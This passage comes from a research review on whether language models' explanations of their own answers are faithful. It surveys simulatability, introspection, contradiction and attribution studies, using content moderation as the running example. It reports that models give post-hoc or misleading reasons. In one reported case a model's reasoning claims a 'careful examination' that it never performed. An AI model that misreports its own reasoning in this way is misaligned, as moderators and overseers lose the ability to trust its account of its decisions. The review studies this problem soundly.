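Human explanations could also mislead the observer. For a question about when people buy more products, the human answer was "economic boom", but the explanation was "being able to use", which was another of the options. The observer answered correctly when it saw only the question, but chose wrongly once it had the explanation.

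Hase and colleagues also had crowd workers rate explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings followed leakage more closely than usefulness. On e-SNLI, explanations that gave away the label without changing the observer's success averaged 3.25. Explanations that helped the observer without giving away the label averaged 2.61, though this group was small and its average is uncertain. If people prefer reasons that give away the label, high plausibility ratings are poor evidence that a reason helps people understand the model.

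Three of the researchers acted as observers on 600 examples. Their results agreed only moderately with T5's, with a rank correlation of 0.29 for whether an explanation helped. They predicted human answers better than T5 did, but T5 was better at predicting the model's answers. Most of the later studies use language models as observers, and a reason that helps another model may not help a human moderator as much.

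### Predicting answers to other questions

An explanation written for one input can't give away the model's answer to a different one. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used different inputs to test what they called counterfactual simulatability. Observers read the original input, the model's answer and its explanation, then either inferred how the model would answer a changed version of the input or decided that the explanation gave no basis for an inference. An observer who read "it implies that women are less qualified" would infer that the model accepts the delighted post and flags "women can't do this job", but would have no basis for predicting how it would treat a joke about Korean names.

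On this account, a good explanation is general, meaning that it supports inferences about other inputs, and precise, meaning that those inferences match what the model does. The researchers tested leading models of the time and found that precision was low and did not correlate with plausibility. Those models are now old, but the lack of correlation fits the crowd ratings that Hase and colleagues had collected.

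The 2023 method does not compare observers who see explanations with observers who don't. If observers would have predicted 80% of the answers without explanations, then 80% accuracy with them means the explanations added nothing. Mayne and colleagues use one of the method's own examples to show another problem. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The observer then has to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is accurate, the observer has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

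*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing comparison by having people and language models predict a model's answers first without its explanations and then with them. The questions came from StrategyQA, an existing collection. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive, but the results cover only one domain, and language models helped generate the changed versions of the questions.

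### Predicting decisions about similar cases

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using seven public datasets that describe each case by a short list of features. The questions, each with two possible answers, were whether a patient has heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer will recur, whether an employee will leave, whether someone earns more than $50,000, how a bank's marketing will turn out, and whom a car should hit in a moral dilemma. Eighteen models, from very small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered and explained their answers.

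The researchers then paired each case with a similar one from the same dataset, usually differing in one or two features. This gave 1,000 pairs per dataset and 7,000 in all. Using existing cases avoids the odd ones that artificial editing can create. When the researchers tried Matton and colleagues' editing method on the breast cancer data, it produced medically inconsistent patient descriptions.

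Five language models acted as observers. Each saw the first case, the model's answer to it and the second case, and predicted the model's second answer. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. Because an observer that is already accurate has little room to improve, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain:

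NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A is the share of correct predictions. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30. This means the explanations reduced the observer's mistakes by a net 30%. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative score means that observers did worse with the explanations. The same nine-point rise from a starting accuracy of 0.90 would give an NSG of 0.90, so scores become unstable when the observer starts out nearly perfect.

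These are the results for ten of the models:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
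| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Every model's explanations helped on average. The highest NSG, 36.5%, came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that runs on a single graphics card. NSG rose steadily with size across the six Qwen 3 models, but the larger Gemini model scored below the smaller one, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%). Allowing more reasoning before the answer raised Sonnet's score slightly and made no clear difference for GPT-5.2.

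Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in the last column highly misleading. That label is a little too strong, because they apply it whenever all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation, without checking whether the observers were already wrong before reading it. Some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused one.

GPT-5.2's explanation of its answer to the driving dilemma was clearly misleading, because the model broke its own stated principle once the sexes were swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation for the same dilemma and also failed to follow it. Dilemmas like this had the lowest average NSG of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning that observers made almost a third more mistakes with its explanations than without them.

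The income data gives little support to the idea that models conceal prejudice, as they seemed to in the bake-sale question. Highly misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble putting the relevant factors into words. Alternatively, sex and race may have had little influence on these particular answers, in which case there was nothing to conceal.

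Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an ideal observer that always predicted the model's most frequent answer. That NSG would be 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, far above the 35.6% and 34.9% that the real observers achieved.

The result also depends on the observer. With explanations, the three weaker observers gained 11 to 12 points of accuracy, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 5. The difference remains when the gain is measured as a share of each observer's mistakes. Calculations from the reported accuracies show that the weaker observers avoided about a third of their mistakes and the stronger two just under a quarter. An observer stronger than any of these might gain even less.

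Without explanations, the observers often expected the model to change its answer when it didn't, and part of the gain came from reducing this error. As an observer, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 20.4% once it had the explanation. Any sensible argument for the first answer might reduce this error, whether or not it described the model's reasons.

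Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, with the drops for the other families in between. Roughly nine-tenths of the improvement remained after the swap. This considerably weakens the title's "positive case for faithfulness", because most of what helped the observers was a reasonable account of why someone might give that answer, and only a small part was specific to the model that gave it.

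### Odd behaviour in real conversations

A plausible explanation is least likely to help when a model does something strange. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used an automated method to collect thousands of such cases. They ran models on prompts mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and generated 30 responses to each prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of them, and wrote a yes-or-no question for detecting it.

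In one conversation, a user asked for an explanation of an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11.

An investigating agent, also running on Opus, then edited the prompt and collected 30 new responses for each edit. When it renamed the two parameters to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. With "upper" and "lower", it appeared in about 57%. Removing the rest of the script left the error rate about the same, and adding a comment that explained what the parameters do reduced it only to 73%. The best explanation is that Gemma treated "max" and "min" as the limits of the range and ignored the arithmetic, which it had often worked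 through correctly a few lines earlier.

A separate judge scored how well the experiments supported each explanation, and the researchers discarded the weaker investigations. Because an investigator can still miss a cause, they used the measured effects of the edits as ground truth rather than the remaining explanations. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They counted the claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. The false claims came from hypotheses that the investigator had thought worth testing, so an observer couldn't dismiss them as implausible.

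Observers read the conversation and judged each claim, with or without the model's answer when asked why it had behaved that way. The observers were five models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the observers' judgements.

Three tools that read a model's internal states did no better. Opus 4.8 scored 0.81 for Gemma's behaviour, both from the conversation alone and with any of the tools. A score of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 means that every true claim gets a higher probability than every false one. One tool lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.79 to 0.65. The tool outputs often described the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The tool with the most readable output produced an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for 3 of 479 claims where the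 edit did matter.

The tool's descriptions could mislead in the same way as a plausible rationale. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the observer concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. It then lowered its probability for the true claim, that changing the default would change the answer, from 0.56 to 0.32.

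Chains of thought also gave misleading reasons. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it every time, and in its reasoning it called the show a big hit. After the investigator moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Why the explanations helped in one study and not the other

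The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Mayne and colleagues measured an NSG of 29.2% for its explanations, while Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift from them. The model reasoned before answering in the first study but not in the main experiments of the second, which may have contributed to the difference.

Stronger observers are not the main reason either. Mayne and colleagues found that stronger observers gain less from explanations, but in the second study even the weakest observer gained nothing from untrained models' explanations.

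Karvonen and colleagues suggest, more convincingly, that the task made the difference. A patient in the heart disease data has about ten listed features. An explanation that names three of them is relevant to most of the changes an observer will be asked about, since the second patient differs in only one or two. A long conversation has far more possible causes, and the explanation may not address the one that the investigator edited. Mayne and colleagues found the same tendency in their own data, where NSG fell as the number of features that differed between the two cases increased.

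Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was unexpected to a capable model. If a model's explanations are the reasons a sensible person would give, they will often be right for ordinary decisions and wrong for unexpected ones. The result therefore does not estimate how often explanations help in everyday cases. But people are most likely to ask for a reason when a model has done something odd, so these cases are relevant in practice.

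The two studies also differed in what the observer saw without the explanation. In the first, it saw only a one-word answer. In the second, it saw the model's whole response, which might already contain much of the reasoning, so a separate explanation could add less.

Content moderation partly resembles both tasks. The model chooses between a few labels, as in the first study, but the input is free text in which any phrase could matter. So a good score on tables of patients is weak evidence that a moderator could use a reason like "it implies that women are less qualified" to predict what the model does next.

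### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used their investigations as training data. After a model's own response, they added a claim about an edit and trained the model to judge it with a yes or no. In the randomNum case, the correct answer was that renaming the parameters would change the response. Qwen3-8B learned from 36,824 such examples, and Qwen3.5-397B from 40,368. The larger model had done its own investigations, so it was not just learning from a stronger investigator.

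After training, both models improved substantially on conversations they had not seen, including artificial ones from a tool that tests models for misbehaviour. Their scores came within 0.03 of the score of Opus 4.8, an outside observer that read the same conversations. On the full set of claims, before the researchers filtered out those with vague causes, the trained models scored slightly higher than Opus.

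The training had included nothing aimed at planted hints, but it also carried over to questions with hints in the prompt. The models had to say whether their answer would change if the hint were removed. Half of the cases were ones where it would. These accuracies follow from the error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report:

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 as outside observer |
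|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, hints in exam questions | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hints in exam questions | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to almost every question. The larger model answered no too often, and even after training it answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer. It had become better at ranking cases by how likely the hint was to matter, but its yes-or-no answers reflected little of this improvement.

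Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The researchers trained the same two models to report the causes that the investigations had found, along with the supporting experiments. They then asked why a model had given an answer that agreed with the user's opinion. Qwen3-8B cited the opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where it had affected the answer and 82% of those where it hadn't, so its explanations barely distinguished the two. Qwen3.5-397B's explanations distinguished them better, at 61% and 31%. Opus 4.8, as the outside observer, cited the opinion every time.

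On unseen conversations, the trained explanations improved the predictions of weak observers but worsened those of strong observers. The explanations often made confident, specific, but wrong claims about what would change the behaviour. A strong observer could already judge well from the conversation, so it had less to gain from an explanation and could be misled into changing a correct prediction. This raises concerns about giving such explanations to expert moderators, although no people took part in the test.

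The two kinds of training may have had different results because recognising a cause is easier than finding one. A yes-or-no question names a possible cause, but to write an explanation the model has to pick one out of everything in the conversation. Explanations may also have improved in ways the test didn't detect. In cases with one clear trigger, the models named it more often after training. Karvonen and colleagues consider this evidence preliminary because the same automated method produced both the training data and the test.

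### Privileged access

If Opus 4.8 can predict Qwen's behaviour about as well as a trained Qwen can, it is unclear what a model adds by explaining itself. Any advantage the model has over an outside observer of its behaviour would have to come from privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that the observer lacks.

The explanation swaps by Mayne and colleagues offer some evidence for it. In all five model families, a model's own explanation helped observers more than one from another family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. In the first of one pair of cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the second case, the employee had been there longer and had more education, and the models gave different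 answers. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's second answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from Sonnet's.

Sonnet was explaining its own decision and had never studied how GPT-5.2 decides. The comparison shows that a model's own explanations fit its behaviour slightly better than another model's explanations do, but an outsider who had watched GPT-5.2 closely might have written an equally good one.

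In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a better-informed outsider. They trained one model to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its response to a prompt would be, or whether it would name an even number. They then trained a second model, the outsider, on the same kind and number of facts about the first. Both had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour on new tasks better than the second does, it must be drawing on something beyond the training examples.

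Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was correct about its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama was correct about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had seen no examples of predictions about its new behaviour.

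Binder and colleagues' main result is that models have privileged access, but Karvonen and colleagues correctly cite them as finding none in tests with hints. Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Models also did no better than simple guessing when predicting a property of a long response, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

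Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about Qwen's behaviour, and then did the same with claims about Llama's. Each model had 23,944 examples. In both cases, the model predicting the other's behaviour did as well as the model predicting its own.

| Test | What the outsider had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues: explanations for decisions about similar cases | Its own reasons for the same answer | Self-explanations better by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |
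| Binder and colleagues: properties of short responses | Training on the target's behaviour | Self-prediction better by 12.8 and 16.7 points of accuracy for the pair Llama and GPT-4o |
| Binder and colleagues: reaction to "Are you sure?" | Training on the target's behaviour | Outsider better by 2 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues: effects of prompt edits | Training on the target's behaviour | No advantage for either |

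The small advantage in the first row might disappear if the outsider had studied the target, so it doesn't conflict with the last row. The second row is harder to dismiss, but it involves much simpler questions. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure how far their negative result extends. They report that Li and colleagues (2026) found a self-prediction advantage for hints with the same two models. They suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that a model with more varied behaviour needs more training before an advantage can appear.

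Researchers also dispute whether a self-prediction advantage shows introspection. *Looking Inward* had each model predict both itself and the other, to rule out that one was simply the better predictor. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models can differ in their training data or in what they tend to learn, and that these differences could produce the advantage without introspection. Testing in both directions doesn't fully answer this objection, since each model might find its own habits easier to learn than the other's.

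Binder and colleagues propose a mechanism that would fit most of these results. A model might compute its response internally, then read off the property in question, such as the second character. That could work for a single word, but not for a whole film review. To predict the effect of a prompt edit this way, the model would also have to compute its response to a different prompt, often a long one, and compare the two responses. Even where the mechanism works, it gives the model access to its answer but not to the cause of that answer. A model could correctly predict that it would label the post about hiring standards offensive without having any information about whether the implication or the words "hire" and "women" caused that label.

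## Checks of whether the reasons are consistent

A model may have no information about what caused its label, but a moderator can still check whether its reasons are consistent. Suppose the model calls the post about hiring standards offensive on one run because it "implies that women are less qualified", and harmless on another because it "says nothing about women's ability". The moderator can tell that one of these reasons misreads the post even before she decides which one. It is harder to tell whether either reason misdescribes how the model arrived at its label.

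### Contradictory explanations

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions in the explanations of the best reason-first model trained on e-SNLI. They took each explanation and wrote statements that contradicted it, by deleting a "not" or swapping one stock phrase for another. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". They then gave the original first sentence and the contradictory statement to a second network, trained to run the task backwards, which wrote a new second sentence that might prompt the model to produce that statement. They gave the model the new pair of sentences and checked whether its explanation matched the contradictory statement word for word.

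In one case, the first sentence described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. The model said this sentence entails that a man is outside in the snow, giving the reason "Snowboarding is done outside." But it said the same sentence contradicts the statement that the man is outside, giving the reason "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search found 1,044 contradictions, 540 of them distinct, from 9,824 test pairs. In a hand-checked sample of 100, 82% of the new sentences were realistic, which suggests about 443 usable cases, or 4.5% of the test set. The search missed any contradiction worded differently from the researchers' list. But three attempts to find contradictions by reading outputs failed, so contradictions were probably rare in ordinary use.

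Camburu and colleagues note that two contradictory explanations can both be faithful. Suppose a model's explanation is that there is a dog in an image when the question is about animals, and that there is no dog when the question is about huskies. The model may have detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second. The error would then be in the model's perception, not in the faithfulness of its explanations.

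The snowboarding model is a real example of this. The network that produced its label received only the explanation as input, so the absurd reason "Snowboarding is not done outside" was part of the cause of the label "contradiction".

### Yes to both questions

Newer models contradict themselves even when no one is trying to make them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models to compare two things, then swapped the two and asked again. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in one of them its explanation was that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those, its explanation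 was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions, on subjects such as film release dates and the lengths of books. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
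- Its answers to all questions of that kind leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

These are some of the rates:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
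| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. It is low partly because that version was cautious and gave no clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With a much larger reasoning budget, this happened on only 6.5% of questions, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because the model sometimes invented grounds for a yes or no. Ambiguous questions also affect the rates, which ran from 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers improved their filter for such questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, which is higher than the rate of unfaithful pairs for the best models. All these models are now old, and current ones may have even lower rates.

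Arcuschin and colleagues think the wording often biased the models towards yes or no, and the models then generated reasons to support that answer. They also consider another explanation, that different wording leads a model to recall different facts. If it recalls 1994 as a film's release date in one question and 1997 in the other, each chain of thought could be a faithful account of what led to the answer.

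To separate the two, the researchers looked at how the reasoning changed. In the median model, the argument changed but the facts didn't in 18% of unfaithful pairs, as with the river and the salt flat. Faulty recall can't explain these. In another 52%, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models chose facts to suit the answer, since the fact was often right in one version and wrong in the other. But faulty recall could also produce that pattern, so the cause of about half the cases is still unclear.

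They also compared a model's reasoning with its own judgement of that reasoning. In one problem from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, the task is to find the whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed to have made a "careful examination of the constraints" and correctly concluded that only n = 1 works. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step to be invalid. This doesn't show that the model noticed the gap while solving the problem, because checking a step is easier than finding a proof. But the reasoning contains no such examination, so it misleads a reader who wants to know how the model reached n = 1.

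Reversing the question works because each version has exactly one right answer. Arcuschin and colleagues note that unfaithfulness is harder to detect in matters of judgement, where several arguments can be valid. "Is this post more offensive than that one?" can be reversed, but a model that answers no to both versions may rate the posts as equally offensive.

### How attribution works

Another kind of check compares a rationale with a feature attribution, which is a numerical estimate of how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Suppose the classifier with the crude rule about "hire" and "women" gives these invented probabilities that a post is offensive, depending on which of the two words an experimenter leaves in:

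| Words left in | Probability of "offensive" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| "hire" only | 0.2 |
| "women" only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Deleting both words from the full post lowers the probability by 0.8, but deleting "women" alone lowers it by 0.7 and deleting "hire" alone lowers it by 0.6. The separate effects add up to 1.3, more than the joint effect, because each word's effect depends on whether the other is present. Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging each word's effect over the orders in which the words could be added. "Women" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its value is 0.45. "Hire" adds 0.1 or 0.6, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.8, the whole rise in probability, and words that make no difference get zero. A text of N words has 2^N subsets, so for real texts researchers estimate the values from a sample of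 subsets.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, were early to apply attribution to free text. A large model trained both to label and to explain could learn the two tasks without sharing information between them, so they proposed two minimum requirements. First, adding noise to the input should make the label and the rationale deteriorate together. Second, the parts of the input that matter most for the label should also matter for the rationale. They measured this with gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input word's representation. Versions of T5 trained on e-SNLI and on commonsense questions did well on both.

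Parcalabescu and Frank object that the thresholds for passing were loose. Even a strict pass would not establish faithfulness, because two sentences can depend on the same words and say opposite things about them. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that the association between label and rationale is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values. It first works out each input word's share of the total contribution to the label. It then does the same for every token of the explanation and averages the results. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares,

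CC-SHAP = Σ p_j · e_j / (√Σp_j² · √Σe_j²),

where p_j is word j's share for the prediction and e_j its share for the explanation. Shares can be negative, if a word made the output less likely, so the score runs from −1 to 1.

For the crude classifier, "hire" has a share of 0.44 and "women" 0.56. If the rationale "it implies that women are less qualified" drew on "lower" (0.3), "standards" (0.4) and "women" (0.3), it would score 0.41. "It contains the words *hire* and *women*" would score 0.99 if it drew equally on those two words. The measure would then rank the faithful rationale above the plausible one. But "it congratulates a company on hiring women" might also draw equally on those two words and score 0.99, although it is false of both the post and the classifier. *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, by Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, makes the general objection that attribution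 tests never assess the content of an explanation.

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank concede that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency. They argue that the other tests compare a model's outputs before and after an edit but never examine the process that produced them. A model could have separate internal pathways for answers and explanations and still give outputs that agree.

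To see how the tests behave, they ran eight of them and CC-SHAP on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Here are the shares of e-SNLI examples that passed six of the tests:

| Test | An example passes if | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | the explanation omits no inserted word that changed the answer | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Suggested answer | the suggestion doesn't sway the model unacknowledged | 1% | 38% | 100% |
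| Shortened reasoning | the answer changes | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Reasoning replaced by dots | the answer changes | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Mistake added to the reasoning | the answer changes | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Reworded reasoning | the answer stays the same | 47% | 71% | 100% |

GPT-2's results on the last five tests support their argument well. The model is too weak to respond much to these edits, so it always passes the two tests that reward a stable answer and always fails the three that require a change. These results don't depend on whether its explanations are accurate. The inserted-word test is an exception. It also rewards a stable answer, but GPT-2 passed it only 58% of the time.

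The disagreement between tests is weaker evidence, because one of them might still measure faithfulness even though they can't all measure the same thing. The inserted-word test is also applied to an explanation written after the answer, while the others are applied to a chain of thought. CC-SHAP also gives puzzling results. On a task of picking which of two sentences defies common sense, GPT-2 got 49% right, about what guessing would achieve, yet its chain of thought had a CC-SHAP score of 0.35, higher than that of any of the ten stronger models.

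Some failures on such tests show more than inconsistency, so the claim that the tests measure only self-consistency goes too far. If a planted suggestion changed the model's answer and the explanation leaves it out, the experimenter knows that the explanation omitted a real influence, even without seeing the model's internals. Passing proves less, and Parcalabescu and Frank are right that it is at most a necessary condition for faithfulness.

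They are less convincing when they suggest looking for overlap between the parameters that produce answers and those that produce explanations. They admit that nobody knows how much overlap to require. More importantly, an explanation could be faithful without any overlap, if one part of the network produced the label and another part accurately described how.

### Highlights that people also choose

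When a model explains its answer by highlighting words in the input, the explanation is easier to compare with attributions than a free-text one. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked four open models to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to find signs of forced labour in news articles. When a model answered correctly, they asked it to pick out the words that supported its answer. They compared these words with those that people had marked, and with the results of an attribution method that traces the score for the chosen label back through the network to the input.

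On the English reviews, three of the models agreed moderately with people, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.53 and 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For forced labour, agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the sign in question. Agreement between the models' highlights and the attributions was close to zero in most comparisons.

Brandl and Eberle also hid the chosen words and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell. The model's words, the attribution's words and the human words all did about equally well, so the result above may not mean that the models' highlights were plausible but unfaithful. However, a model could pass this test too by imitating people. The annotators marked their words without reference to any of these models, but words like "dull" and "lifeless" in a film review are likely to influence any competent classifier.

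The near-zero agreement with attributions is also hard to interpret. The attribution method assigned much of the importance to words in the task instructions, which neither people nor models could mark. Without a limit, models marked about 80% of the words in a review, compared with about 30% for people. The researchers therefore capped the number of words, so the highlights partly reflect their choice of cap.

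### Asking for the same reason in different ways

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on a task with clearer structure. In entity resolution, a model decides whether two records describe the same thing. For example, a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 are different cameras, and the model number should matter more to the decision than the sensor. The researchers asked the models to score the importance of each field or word, and to edit the pair of records so that the answer would reverse.

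They made these requests with three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that included worked examples. They turned off random sampling so that differences came mostly from the prompts. For each pair of prompts, they compared a model's rankings of the fields using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. ChatGPT-5 averaged 0.61 to 0.66, and Claude only 0.31 to 0.37. Rankings of whole fields also correlated weakly with rankings of the words inside them, often near zero. When a model edited individual words to reverse its answer, the words it changed held, on average, at most a quarter of the importance it had assigned, which is difficult to defend if changing them could reverse the answer.

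To test the scores against the models' behaviour, the researchers removed the highest-ranked fields in stages and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A lower number means that the fields mattered more. Self-explanations averaged between 0.15 and 0.32 across models and prompts. CERTA, a method that finds influential fields by changing them and querying the model again, averaged 0.03 to 0.04. CERTA's edits also reversed the answer every time, as expected, since it keeps searching until the answer changes. The models' own word-level edits reversed the answer 62% to 78% of the time.

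Teofili and colleagues conclude that there is a substantial gap between how plausible self-explanations are and how much they reveal about causes. CERTA's results show how much better an explanation can be. But the scores were several times lower than they would have been if removing the fields a model named had made no difference. The models named many fields that mattered, although some of that success may again come from common sense about cameras. The researchers also built a method that needs less computation than CERTA. It searches mainly among the features a model names under all three prompts, and its results were nearly as good as CERTA's.

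These explanations were numbers and edited records, so the results may not carry over to sentences. Still, the unstable rankings are a reason for caution when asking a model for its *main* reason. If a moderator worded her request differently, the model might give "it treats hiring women as a concession" first instead of "it implies that women are less qualified", even though nothing about the decision had changed.

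### Standing by a reason

Nguyen and colleagues test whether a model's stated reason is sufficient for its answer. They give the model its reason and have it write other inputs that the reason could fit. Then they run the model on those inputs and compare the answers with the original one. If the reason is "it implies that women are less qualified", the model might write "women can't do this job" and "she only got in on a quota". If it then labels the second post harmless, the reason wasn't sufficient for the original label.

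Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one collection of inputs and insufficient for another, unless every input that fits the explanation gets the same answer. Letting the model choose the inputs therefore favors the model, but they report that explanations were still insufficient and that larger and more capable models did no better.

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked the model this question directly in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*. They tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Ministral with 8 billion, on five collections of potentially toxic text. Their method has three stages, illustrated below with invented reasons for the post about hiring standards.

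In the first stage, the researchers ask the model whether the post is toxic and why. The model answers yes and gives three reasons: the post implies that women are less qualified, it presents hiring them as a concession, and it discourages women from applying. In the second stage, the researchers show the model the post and the three reasons again and ask whether the verdict needs any more reasons, from the post or from outside knowledge. A consistent model should answer no. In the third stage, they show it one reason at a time and ask whether that reason is enough. By the researchers' rule, it should answer yes each time, because a single violation makes a post toxic.

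If the model had called the post non-toxic, the researchers would instead use the third stage to leave out one reason at a time and ask the model whether the rest were enough. The model should say no, on the view that a post is safe only if every reason for thinking so holds.

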